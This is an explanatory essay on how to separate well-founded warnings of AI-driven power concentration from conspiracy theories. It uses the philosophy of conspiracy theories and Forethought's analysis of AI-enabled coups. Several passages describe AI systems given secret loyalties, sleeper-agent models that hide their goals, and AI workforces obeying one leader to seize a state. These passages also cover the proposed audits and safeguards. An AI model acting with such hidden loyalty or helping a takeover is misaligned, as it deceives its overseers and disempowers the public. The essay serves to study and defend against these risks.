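# Telling warranted warnings of AI power concentration apart from conspiracy thinking

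## Conspiracies, conspiracy theories and warnings about AI

AI power concentration occurs when control over artificial intelligence gives a few people power that others can no longer check. Some researchers warn that a company, a government or a handful of people inside one could reach that position within a decade or so. Other people claim that AI companies already influence the public in secret. Both kinds of claim often involve a small group, hidden action and enormous stakes, so they can sound like conspiracy theories, a label most people use to dismiss a claim. But some claims that fit the label were correct. In the Watergate affair of the 1970s, men working for US President Richard Nixon's re-election burgled their opponents' offices, and the White House covered it up. Telling a well-supported warning from a baseless one requires a few terms, most of which philosophers and historians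 developed while studying other kinds of suspicion.

### Plots and theories about plots

A conspiracy is two or more people acting together in secret toward an end that others would object to. For example, two bakers in a small town conspire if they privately agree to raise the price of bread. Some philosophers don't require that others would object. In *Popper Revisited* (1995), Charles Pigden defines a conspiracy as any secret plan by a group to influence events partly by covert action, which includes Churchill's admirable wartime plotting. Under this looser definition, anyone who tells a friend about a surprise party has offered a conspiracy theory, and 1000-Word Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* (2020) accepts this implication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* suggests adding a condition such as nefarious intent, and requiring that others would object has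 a similar effect.

In the neutral sense, a conspiracy theory is an explanation that gives a conspiracy a central role. If a customer sees two bakers raise their prices by the same amount on the same morning and concludes that they agreed to do it, she holds a conspiracy theory, whether or not she is right. By this definition, everyone believes some conspiracy theories. IAI's *What Are Conspiracy Theories?* gives the example of the plot by Guy Fawkes and his friends to blow up the English Parliament in 1605, and points out that the standard account of the September 11 attacks, in which 19 al-Qaeda members worked together in secret, also qualifies.

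In everyday speech, the term is pejorative. When the baker's brother tells the customer "that's just a conspiracy theory", he means that she is being silly. Some psychologists build this pejorative sense into their definitions. *Latent Profile Analysis of Generic Conspiracy Beliefs* (Karlsson, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) quotes one that begins "an unverified and relatively implausible allegation of conspiracy" and goes on to require that the plotters be almost supernaturally wicked and powerful. The philosopher Räikkä defends a definition close to ordinary usage, in which a conspiracy theory has to conflict with the generally accepted explanation. But if conspiracy theories are implausible by definition, nobody can ask whether a given one is plausible. Most philosophers therefore prefer the neutral sense, although they disagree about whether being a conspiracy theory should count against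 a claim.

An official account is the explanation that the responsible authority gives at the time. If a train is late and the operator announces a signal failure, that is the official account, and a passenger who suspects an unannounced strike is contradicting it. The philosopher David Coady defines conspiracy theories by this opposition to the official account. His definition and the neutral one often pick out the same theories, but the official account of September 11, which is itself about a conspiracy, is a conspiracy theory only under the neutral definition. 1000-Word Philosophy notes that authorities may give conflicting stories or none, so sometimes there is no official account to contradict. This is true of most forecasts about AI, since no authority can give an account of an event that has not happened.

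### Popper and Hofstadter

Much of the suspicion that educated people feel toward conspiracy theories goes back to two mid-century writers. The first, the philosopher Karl Popper, attacked what he called "the conspiracy theory of society" in *The Open Society and Its Enemies*. This is the view that to explain a social phenomenon is to find the people who wanted and planned it. Popper considered it a secular leftover of Homer's religion, with powerful men in place of the scheming gods. He agreed that conspiracies happen, but thought that few succeed because things rarely turn out as anyone intends. He thought social science should explain the results nobody intended. For example, every family that moves to a town for its cheap houses pushes prices up a little, though none of them wants that.

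Philosophers left Popper's argument alone for decades. Hagen (2022), in *A Bibliography and Brief History of the Philosophy of Conspiracy Theories*, dates the current debate to 1995, when Pigden criticized Popper. Pigden grants that the theory Popper attacked is false, but adds that practically nobody holds it. Under that theory, every social event is the result of a successful plot. Even politicians who see plots everywhere try to foil them, so they must believe that plots can fail. And the fact that not every event is a conspiracy has no bearing on whether a particular event was one. History could also be mostly blunders and still contain many conspiracies, since many blunders, such as Watergate, are failed conspiracies.

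Pigden seems right that Popper's conclusion doesn't logically justify rejecting a particular claim without reading it. Popper's argument is still a useful reminder to ask whether an outcome could have come about without anyone planning it. For example, a chip maker may have come to dominate its market without any plot.

The other writer, the historian Richard Hofstadter (1964), described in *The Paranoid Style in American Politics* a way of talking about politics marked by "heated exaggeration, suspiciousness, and conspiratorial fantasy". He traced it from a panic of the 1790s over the Bavarian Illuminati, a small club of Enlightenment rationalists, through the campaigns against Freemasons and Catholics to the anti-Communists of his own day. One anti-Communist, Robert Welch, had concluded that President Eisenhower was a conscious Communist agent.

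Hofstadter said outright that he meant "paranoid style" as an insult, though not as a diagnosis. People who borrow the phrase tend to leave out his concession that style concerns how people believe an idea more than whether it is true, and that someone can argue for a sound demand in the paranoid style. He thought that paranoid writing usually starts from defensible judgments, such as that a secret society of influential men with special obligations to each other could threaten the civil order. So on Hofstadter's own terms, showing that a warning sounds paranoid does not refute it. Malik (2024), in *On the legacy of the paranoid style in American politics*, calls Hofstadter brilliant but often wrong about both the paranoid style and populism, and thinks that his mistakes have shaped much of the later debate.

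### Why people worry about AI and power

Stead and Hobbs set three conditions for the extreme form of AI power concentration in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. AI must let one actor or a small group acquire power, they must use that power to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement must become so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A large market share alone is not the kind of power concentration that worries researchers.

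Warnings about power concentration single out AI because it could replace the people whose cooperation power has always required. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career advice group 80,000 Hours, points out that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that running Amazon takes 1.5 million. Anyone who needs that many workers has to persuade them that the project is at least acceptable, which someone with an AI workforce would not have to do. This concern underlies warnings of AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes power by relying on advanced AI instead of human supporters. It also underlies warnings of secret loyalties, which are hidden dispositions that someone deliberately builds into an AI system to make it serve a particular person or group. 80,000 Hours also lists forces that work against concentration. Competition may keep strong models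 in many hands, and most of today's powerful people would lose out if one rival took everything.

The worry has some basis in the present, because a few companies and governments control the strongest systems and much of what they do is not public. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in early 2026, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that both companies have models far more powerful than any they have released. Companies also seem to be disclosing less. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a yearly scoring of AI developers' openness, the average fell from 58 out of 100 to 40, although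 Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* cautions that the scoring criteria changed that year, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Governments can be just as secretive. In August 2026, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing the most advanced models, but it had still not published the framework in September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The big AI companies had read it by then, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview, according to Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents, as Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration then declined to produce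 key papers, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. None of this is evidence of a plot, since companies and governments keep secrets for many ordinary reasons, but it does mean that outsiders often cannot check what they are doing.

### What the warnings have in common with conspiracy theories

Warnings about AI power concentration share four surface features with the theories that Hofstadter collected.

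- **A small group.** Hofstadter's sources blamed Masons, Jesuits or a ring of international gold dealers. In an invented scenario that 80,000 Hours uses to illustrate the risk, the executives of two AI companies end up steering the world's major decisions.
- **Secrecy.** Anti-Masons believed that Masonic editors had muzzled the press, which explained why nobody read about Masonic crimes. In the 80,000 Hours scenario the executives' AI systems filter the news, the government briefings and the advice people get from chatbots, so that everything the public reads is reassuring.
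- **Very high stakes.** The paranoid spokesman, Hofstadter wrote, "is always manning the barricades of civilization". The AI warnings concern who will make all the important decisions about the future, possibly for good.
- **Insiders who know.** Anti-Masons had their ex-Masons, anti-Catholics their runaway nuns, and anti-Communists their ex-Communists. Hofstadter thought that such movements gave these "renegades" special authority because they had seen the secret from within. Much of the news about AI companies likewise comes from current and former staff; Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, many of them unnamed.

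Warnings about AI power concentration do resemble conspiracy theories, and people who give these warnings know it. 80,000 Hours concedes that its coup scenarios "may sound far-fetched". But the Gunpowder Plot had all four features too: a small band of men, secrecy, a plan to kill the king and his Parliament, and an anonymous letter that exposed the plot. True accounts of plots have these features for the same reason that false ones do, so the features barely help to tell them apart.

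Hofstadter's paranoid sees every decisive event as the result of somebody's will, but several of the routes that Stead and Hobbs describe need no scheming. One company or country might gradually build up a lead, or automation might make most people's labour worth so little that they lose their bargaining power. A warning about such a route is not a conspiracy theory, even in the neutral sense.

People apply the label "conspiracy theory" to AI claims anyway, and sometimes to beliefs about the technology itself. Heaven (2025), in *How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time*, compared belief in artificial general intelligence, a machine smarter than humans that can do everything, to conspiracy thinking and called such a machine "a dream, unmoored from reality". About a year later, as Mills reported, an unreleased version of Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann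 hypothesis, a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Heaven was right that the machine did not exist, since no model had yet surpassed people in virtually every field, but "unmoored from reality" is now hard to defend.

### Two ways to be wrong

People can make two mistakes when judging a claim about a plot. One is to believe in a plot that does not exist. In 1836 Maria Monk published a book claiming that priests at a Montreal convent made nuns pregnant and that the infants were baptized and then killed. Hofstadter thought it probably had more American readers than any other book of its time until *Uncle Tom's Cabin*. People kept believing it even after Monk's mother testified that her daughter had been confused since a childhood head injury. Such beliefs harm the accused, and often the believers too. Karlsson and colleagues cite research linking belief in unfounded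 conspiracy theories to prejudice, violence and lower willingness to get vaccinated, though such studies are often correlational and don't establish which causes which.

The opposite mistake is to dismiss a real plot. Pigden's example is the Spycatcher trial in Australia, in which the British government tried to stop a former intelligence officer from publishing his memoirs. The lawyer Malcolm Turnbull suggested to Sir Robert Armstrong, Britain's Cabinet Secretary, that the government had earlier let a friendly conservative journalist publish similar secrets so that they would come out through someone it trusted. Armstrong replied that this was "a very ingenious conspiracy theory" and quite untrue. Pigden thinks Turnbull was probably right, because the government's alternative story requires astonishingly incompetent lawyers. He has inferred this and not proved it, but Armstrong had already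 used the label to dismiss the claim in court. IAI's *The truth about conspiracy theories* gives the bigger example of the American and British governments calling people "conspiracy theorists" for doubting the grounds for invading Iraq in 2003. The weapons that were supposed to justify the war were never found.

With AI, believing a false warning and dismissing a true one may not be equally harmful. A regulator who pursues an imaginary plot wastes time and wrongs some people, but can usually stop. If Stead and Hobbs's condition of entrenchment were ever met, nobody could afterwards correct the mistake of dismissing a true warning. This is a good reason to investigate warnings that look unlikely, though it doesn't make them more likely to be true.

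### Warranted is not the same as true

A claim is warranted if the evidence available at the time supports it well enough. Cardiff University's *Conspiracy theories and their epistemology* uses the example of a knife with Amanda's fingerprints on it. The prints justify the belief that Amanda held the knife, because that is the best explanation for them. If a forger had planted the prints, the belief would be false, but it would still be warranted for a detective who had seen no sign of the forgery. A neighbour who said Amanda had held the knife purely because he disliked her would be making an unwarranted claim, even if it turned out to be true.

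The same holds for conspiracies. Keeley (1999), one of the philosophers who started the modern debate, stressed that he was asking which explanations deserve assent, not whether any particular one is true. Hofstadter admitted that lax security had let some Communists into the American government, so an accuser who named officials at random could have hit a real one, but would have deserved no credit for it. The gap between being warranted and being right is even wider for forecasts. A warning that some company could seize power may be warranted even if nothing happens, perhaps because people heeded it and put safeguards in place.

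A long run of outcomes is therefore a much better test of someone's judgment than a single outcome. Calibration is how closely people's stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days is well calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them, and overconfident if it rains on forty. Anyone who assigns probabilities to many conspiracy claims can check their calibration in the same way, provided that the truth about enough of those claims eventually comes out.

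## Separating what is documented, inferred and forecast in a warning

Most warnings combine several claims, and each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Suppose the customer who noticed the two bakers' prices warns her neighbours: "The bakers put their prices up on the same morning. They agreed on it in private, because they want to ruin the third bakery. By next year they'll be able to charge whatever they like, and small shops are closing everywhere anyway." The first step in judging her warning is to separate these claims, because nobody can sensibly give a single yes or no to all of them.

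Her warning contains five kinds of claim. The price rise is a documented fact, which anyone can check by comparing receipts. The private agreement is an alleged hidden act. To support it, she needs evidence such as a letter or a witness, or at least a pattern that bakers acting separately would be unlikely to produce. The wish to ruin the third bakery is an alleged intention. Even proof of the agreement wouldn't establish it, since the bakers may have agreed to raise prices because flour had become expensive. What the bakers will be able to do next year is a forecast, which can only rest on trends and reasons to expect them to continue. In warnings about AI, the forecast usually concerns what the technology will make possible. The closing of small shops is a structural trend, and it could leave the two bakers with the whole town even if they had never spoken to each other.

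People often let good evidence for one part of a warning stand in for missing evidence for another. The neighbours see that the receipts are real and conclude that the plot is too. Hofstadter similarly wrote that paranoid literature tends to start from defensible judgments. Sceptics make the reverse mistake when they treat disproof of one part as disproof of another. Someone who proves that the bakers never met has refuted the alleged plot, but the third bakery may still close.

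### The risk factors in *AI-Enabled Coups*

One of the most detailed warnings about AI and power is *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. The paper examines how a small group, or even one person, could use such AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. It identifies three risk factors: AI workforces that are loyal to an institution's leaders, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to capabilities that would help someone take power. The argument for each starts from something observable and ends in a forecast.

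The argument about loyal workforces starts from the fact that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders. Davidson and his co-authors forecast that AI will be able to do those people's jobs, and worry that leaders will get systems that obey them personally. They don't expect this by default, because they think there will be strong pressure to make military and government AI follow the law. But they argue it could still happen, because leaders have the motive and authority to push for obedient systems, it is hard to specify what a machine should do when lawful authorities disagree, and a war could rush everyone. In one of their scenarios, an army facing a rival power replaces soldiers with robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first. The scenario doesn't require anyone to be planning a coup when the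 army buys the robots.

The existing evidence for secret loyalties is a set of experiments in which researchers built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their real goals until they can act on them. Davidson and colleagues cite these to argue that secret loyalties are "not merely speculation". That is fair, but the experiments show only that researchers can deliberately build a crude hidden disposition, not that any company has built one into a product. Davidson and colleagues also describe the deception in existing models as basic and easy to discover, and thought that in April 2025 it would have been very difficult to slip a secret loyalty into a prominent system unnoticed.

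Their worry about secret loyalties therefore depends on what happens once AI does most AI research. An executive could then have AI systems insert a loyalty, with few human colleagues to notice. Each generation of systems could build the same loyalty into the next, including systems that an army eventually buys. Davidson and his co-authors leave open whether auditors would detect it. Detection methods will improve too, but the auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are checking, or too little access to its models.

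The argument about exclusive access has the most documentation behind it. When Davidson and his two co-authors were writing, only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test for AI models. They expect the number of leading developers to shrink because costs are rising, because the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead, and because a government might merge the developers into one national project. The chief executive or a senior official in the winning organization could then demand the strongest models for personal use, citing security or productivity. Davidson and his co-authors also list evidence against this forecast. Only four groups developed the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, but more than twenty have done so since. Developers that fall behind can also copy or steal the leaders' work.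 They consider these points weaker than their own, but listing them shows readers who disagree which facts are in dispute.

A coup doesn't take a large army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981. There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but mature democracies have rarely had them. So this history is much better evidence that a small force can be enough than that one could succeed in a mature democracy. The claim about democracies depends on the forecast that AI will remove the need for willing soldiers.

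### A conditional warning that accuses nobody

Davidson and colleagues say that all three risk factors require AI much more advanced than any that existed in April 2025. Two of them, loyal workforces and secret loyalties, also require governments and armies to put AI systems into important positions. The warning is therefore conditional. A few people could take over a country if AI becomes this capable and they control it without safeguards.

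The warning lacks the two parts that would make it an accusation, a hidden act and an intention. The three authors say they make no claims about how many people would want to seize power this way. They think the most likely culprit is someone who at first wants only a moderate amount of power. The villain of their longest scenario, Dr. Nathan Reeves, who fills the American military with machines loyal to himself, is fictional. A conspiracy theory in the neutral sense has to explain something by a conspiracy, and a warning about what somebody might do doesn't yet explain anything.

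Davidson and his co-authors call the risk significant if nobody acts, but they don't give an overall probability. Their most specific figure is for an intermediate step. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much progress as the previous three years had. On the AXRP podcast episode *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the figure "very made up". He thought it fairly likely that very few companies would develop superintelligent AI and that their chief executives would want somewhat more influence. He was much less sure that an executive would do something as egregious as ordering that a model be made secretly loyal. He also pointed out that an army would run hundreds of different AI systems on different equipment, so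 making all of them answer to one person might be too hard even for a company whose own model was secretly loyal.

Some invented numbers show why it helps to estimate each step separately. Suppose there is an 80% chance that AI becomes capable enough. If it does, suppose there is a 50% chance that a few people gain exclusive control of it, then a 50% chance that one of them tries to seize power, and then a 50% chance that the attempt works. The chance of a coup by this route is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 10%. Someone who accepts the other estimates but puts the chance of an attempt at 10% gets 2%. The two totals differ fivefold even though both people agree about how capable AI will become, so another benchmark result won't settle their disagreement.

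In the same AXRP interview, Davidson made one claim about the present, which was that Elon Musk was altering the instructions of Grok, his company's chatbot, to make it promote political views Musk likes. Because this is a claim about an act, it needs evidence of what the instructions were and who changed them. Davidson used it to illustrate that executives enjoy having extra influence, and didn't present it as part of a plot to seize the country.

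The safeguards that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose also look like precautions. They want developers to:

- write rules against helping with coups into their contracts with governments and their model specs, the documents that describe how a model should behave
- have several independent groups try to make the models break those rules
- audit models for secret loyalties, including the training data and the code
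- secure the systems against everyone, including senior executives
- tell outsiders what their models can do and how they are using their computing power
- share powerful capabilities with several independent groups.

The three authors think governments should require all of this and build enough expertise to check it. They also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and prevent any one person from commanding enough of it to stage a coup. They would avoid a single national AI project unless it were necessary to reduce other risks.

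These measures would make sense even in a company where every executive was honest, just as a bank can require two signatures on a large payment without accusing its clerks of theft. Davidson and colleagues admit that some would be awkward in practice. An AI system that refuses to insert secret loyalties into models might also refuse to help an honest scientist who needs a disloyal model to test an audit. They suggest allowing such work but logging it for review, or requiring several people to approve it. The rules may also be unclear, and if AI systems everywhere deferred to a committee on what they meant, the committee could stage the coup. A leader gaining power might remove many of the protections, although Davidson and colleagues hope that early agreement would make this harder.

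### Concentration that nobody has to plan

Power could also become concentrated gradually and mostly in the open. Rose Hadshar, one of the three Forethought authors, describes this kind of process in the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration. *AI-Enabled Coups* mentions a version of it but leaves it out of the analysis. A company with a monopoly on advanced AI might, without breaking any law, keep growing faster than the rest of the country until it owned most of the country's wealth. To use invented figures, a company that makes up 1% of an economy and grows 50% a year while everything else grows 3% would make up half of the economy in about twelve years. Real companies rarely sustain growth like that, and Davidson and colleagues take no position on how plausible the scenario is.

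They also describe how citizens could lose power without anyone taking it from them. Governments funded mainly by oil often become less accountable because they don't depend on taxing their people. The same could happen to a government that collected most of its revenue from a few AI companies. Its leaders would have less economic reason to care whether ordinary people prospered, even if nobody who drafted the tax law intended that.

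Unlike evidence for a plot, evidence for a structural claim consists of costs, market shares and tax receipts, which may support or undercut the claim. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar report that the cost of developing the most advanced models rises about 2.5-fold a year, while the computing power needed to reach any given level of performance falls about threefold. After two years, developing the most advanced model would cost over six times as much, but matching today's best model would take about a ninth of the computing power. Smaller developers can therefore afford to match older models, though fewer and fewer can afford to build the most advanced ones. Whether this concentrates power depends on how much advantage a lead of a year or two gives.

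The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, is also concerned with influence that operates in plain sight. *The AGI Mythology*, published by the institute, calls artificial general intelligence (AGI) "the argument to end all arguments". It cites a public White House order of January 2025 on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The institute also thinks that the people who talk most about existential risk from AGI have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry. Whether or not this is right, it doesn't require a secret agreement, because a scientist who sincerely tells newspapers that a machine could end the world also tells investors that the machine will be powerful. Whether a warning benefits the person who gives it is a separate question from whether it is true.

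A trend that develops in the open can still be dangerous, and laws on competition, tax or procurement can address it without anyone having to prove a crime. Someone who hears a structural warning as an accusation will look for plotters, find none and conclude that there is nothing to worry about.

### Heaven's case against the forecast

The strongest criticism of these warnings is Heaven's comparison of belief in AGI to conspiracy thinking, which concerns the forecast. If AGI is a fantasy, as he thinks, the coup warning fails at its first step, because Davidson and his co-authors are concerned with AI that beats top human experts at things like weapons design, strategy and hacking.

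AGI is not literally a conspiracy theory. A conspiracy theory in the neutral sense needs people conspiring in secret, and the heads of AI companies say in interviews that they are trying to build AGI. Heaven's comparison is about how people believe in AGI, much as Hofstadter's was about style. It still deserves an answer, because people can believe in a technology for bad reasons.

Heaven begins with the fact that AGI doesn't exist. In his article, the philosopher Shannon Vallor points out that people have heard about the computer age and the internet age before, but computers and the internet were real. That is a good reason to treat AGI as a forecast rather than a fact, but not to call it a delusion, since every invention once didn't exist.

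Heaven also sees a belief flexible enough to survive failed predictions. This parallel is partly fair, because "AGI" has no agreed definition and people can easily move the predicted date. The best test is whether believers make predictions that could be shown to be wrong. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made one in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). Instead of AGI, they predict a "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has when it would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of them now expect this in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They also reported that the speed of progress they now believe in had less than a 4% chance under even their most aggressive earlier model, and discussed why the model had failed. People with an unfalsifiable belief don't usually publish their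 errors like this, although doing so doesn't make the new forecast right.

Another parallel is the promise of hidden truths that only believers have uncovered. Heaven has a point here, and it has become stronger since he wrote. Much of the recent excitement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and Anthropic gave it unusual access. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. METR disclosed the redactions and added that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. So outsiders have to take part of the case on trust, though anyone can test the models that are on sale.

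Finally, Heaven compares AGI to a hope of salvation. Some people in the industry do talk that way, but hoping for an outcome doesn't make it less likely, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar don't hope for the outcome they warn about. Heaven could reply that dread can cloud judgment as much as hope can. That is true, and it is a reason to look at the measurements.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's tests of public models. METR rates the difficulty of a task by how long people take to finish it, and in its original results the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer, and that some abilities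 were still improving exponentially. Models do less well at work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

AI is also speeding up its own development, which matters because the coup warning depends heavily on automated research. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR guessed that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, quotes Anthropic's stock-market filing, in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration by AI. She thinks it has already met the threshold. Cotra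 works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted parts.

Results like these count heavily against Heaven's premise, but the forecasts may still be too confident. Lifland and colleagues give a 35–65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. However, their biggest single source is the heavily redacted METR report, and they warn that their hurried modelling may contain errors. Davidson, in *Updates from METR report* (2026), expects full automation of AI research much sooner than he did before, but considers a runaway acceleration after that "far from inevitable", because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold it back.

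Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a better objection than Heaven's, accepting the capabilities but questioning what follows from them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call advanced AI transformative but argue that it will affect society only as fast as people and organizations change, which is slowly. Their argument is strong against coup scenarios with loyal or secretly loyal machines, because an army first has to buy those machines, test them and hand over its weapons. It is weaker against scenarios with exclusive access, because a few people with a far better hacking system than anyone else's wouldn't have to wait for the rest of society to adopt it. They would still need to find systems to hack that would give them power.

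### One warning taken apart

Warnings that circulate in public are usually less careful than Forethought's. Here is an invented but typical example: "AI companies are sitting on models stronger than anything they sell. Their bosses are secretly making them loyal to themselves, because they want to rule. In a few years those models will be able to take over a country, and the technology is ending up in fewer and fewer hands anyway."

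| Part of the warning | Kind of claim | What would support it | The evidence in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies hold models stronger than those they sell | Documented fact | Company statements, insiders, outside tests | Good: Mills reported it of Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Bosses are secretly making them loyal to themselves | Alleged hidden act | An audit, training records, a witness | None in *AI-Enabled Coups*; Davidson and colleagues thought it very difficult to do unnoticed in April 2025 |
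| They want to rule | Alleged intention | Private messages, plans, repeated conduct | None in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which leaves motives open |
| In a few years the models could take over a country | Forecast | Capability trends, and reasons to expect control of weapons or institutions | Strong on rising capability; disputed on the rest, as Kapoor and colleagues expect institutions to change slowly |
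| The technology is ending up in fewer hands | Structural trend | Costs, market shares, number of developers | Mixed: costs at the front are rising, but more groups have been building expensive models |

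## Whether being a conspiracy theory counts against a claim

If someone warns that several people have secretly acted together, that part of the warning is a conspiracy theory in the neutral sense. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether this alone is a reason to doubt the claim. Particularists think people must judge each conspiracy theory on its own evidence. Generalists think conspiracy theories, or some definable class of them, deserve suspicion as such. Joel Buenting and Jason Taylor coined the two names in 2010. Most philosophers who take a side now call themselves particularists.

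In an invented example, a columnist writes that the chief executive of the AI company Northlake and three engineers have built a secret loyalty into its chatbot, which quietly favours him whenever his interests are at stake. Northlake denies it, and the columnist has published no evidence. Both camps would agree that nobody should believe her yet, but for different reasons.

### The case for particularism

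Particularists start from the fact that people often conspire. Nearly everyone accepts that Watergate was a conspiracy, so an explanation can't be implausible merely because it involves a conspiracy. On their podcast, Addison and M R. X. Dentith discuss a paper Dentith wrote with fellow philosophers Kurtis Hagen and Charles Pigden. Its argument relies on conspiracies being fairly common. If people hardly ever conspired, any theory about a conspiracy would start at a disadvantage, like a diagnosis of a very rare disease. Since people do conspire, a bad conspiracy theory must be bad for some other reason, for example because the supposed plotters never met.

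Dentith (2023), in *Some Conspiracy Theories*, quotes Pigden's description of generalism as a "modern-day superstition". Basham, in *Conspiracy Theory Particularism, Both Moral and Epistemic, Versus Generalism*, complains that generalism "tells us what to think before we've thought about it". Particularists also worry about the practical effects of dismissing theories without examining them, and their favorite example is how people who doubted the case for invading Iraq were treated. Basham thinks that judging theories case by case has worked well, exposing real conspiracies and discrediting faulty conspiracy theories.

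Particularists needn't believe many conspiracy theories. Dentith allows that some may even think most turn out to be unwarranted when investigated. A particularist would ask the Northlake columnist who her source on the engineers was, and whether an auditor could search the chatbot for signs of the loyalty. If she had no answer, a particularist would reject her claim for lack of evidence, and wouldn't think calling it a conspiracy theory added anything to the case against it.

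### Is the dispute only about words?

Boudry and Napolitano (2023), in *Why We Should Stop Talking about Generalism and Particularism*, think that particularists have won too easily. If a conspiracy theory is any explanation that involves a conspiracy, particularism is trivially true, because Watergate shows that believing one can be rational. Buenting and Taylor listed the philosopher Steve Clarke as a generalist, but he objected that he had always accepted the Watergate conspiracy. By that standard, Boudry and Napolitano say, no philosopher or social scientist has ever been a generalist. But generalists can win just as easily by defining a conspiracy theory as an unfounded theory about a conspiracy, which makes all conspiracy theories unfounded.

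Two readers of the Northlake column could therefore both think that the accusation lacks evidence, that it isn't absurd and that somebody should audit the chatbot. They would still disagree about whether being a conspiracy theory counts against a claim if one used the term only for foolish claims and the other used it neutrally. Boudry and Napolitano prefer to ask separately what the term should mean and whether bad theories about conspiracies have the same flaws. On the second question, they distinguish "lumpers", who look for common patterns, from "splitters", who concentrate on the differences between cases.

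Dentith and Tsapos (2024), in *Why We Should Talk about Generalism and Particularism*, reply that particularists have argued for the neutral definition, not just stipulated it, on the grounds that a pejorative one would settle the question in advance. They add that several particularists, including Hagen and David Coady, instead define conspiracy theories by their opposition to an official account, and still think each theory needs its own assessment.

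The example of Coady and Hagen is the better reply, because their position isn't trivial. People who all accept that Watergate was a conspiracy can still disagree about whether contradicting an official account should count against a theory.

The neutral definition also matters less than it seems to for a claim like the columnist's. Davidson and his colleagues warned that an executive might one day have AI systems insert a secret loyalty with hardly any human help. If Northlake's chief executive had done this alone, the claim that he did would not be a conspiracy theory, because a conspiracy takes at least two people. But an auditor would look for the same traces in the chatbot, and the public would have just as much reason to care.

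### Harris's argument from past theories

In 2022 the philosopher Keith Harris argued for suspicion of conspiracy theories without using the term as an insult. By "conspiracy theory" he means a theory that alleges a conspiracy and contradicts the consensus of the relevant epistemic authorities. These are the people a society treats as experts because of their credentials and positions, such as structural engineers when a bridge collapses. Harris doesn't require them to be reliable, so conspiracy theories in his sense aren't false by definition.

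He then considers how often such theories have been true. People invent them about almost anything, so the famous ones are a small fraction of the total. When the cargo ship *Ever Given* blocked the Suez Canal in March 2021, some people linked it to Hillary Clinton. When Donald Trump gave his farewell address on a stage with 17 flags, some followers of the QAnon conspiracy theory took the number as a signal, because Q is the 17th letter of the alphabet. Harris concludes that the overwhelming majority of these theories have been false, so before examining the specific evidence for a new one, we should assume that it is probably false too. This argument is called a pessimistic meta-induction, after a similar argument that today's scientific theories are probably false because most past ones were.

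The particularists' appeal to history should rest on the share of conspiracy theories that were right, not on the number of real conspiracies. Theft is common too, but someone who suspects a thief whenever their keys are missing will usually be wrong.

Harris does not dispute what he calls weak particularism, the view that we should accept or reject a theory based on the evidence for and against it. Strong particularism adds that there is no evidence against conspiracy theories as a class. Harris disagrees because he thinks their poor record is such evidence, though strong evidence for a particular theory can still outweigh that record.

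Dentith objects that the sample is skewed, because the theories known to be unwarranted are ones that somebody has investigated, and they don't show that the uninvestigated ones are unwarranted too. This is fair, but the skew could go either way. Competent plotters keep some true theories out of the record, while nobody bothers to investigate thousands of silly ones like the theory about the flags. Harris also points out that conspiracy theories often contradict each other, so we can tell that some are false without investigating them. If five theories blame five different groups for the same murder, and each says its group acted alone, at least four are false.

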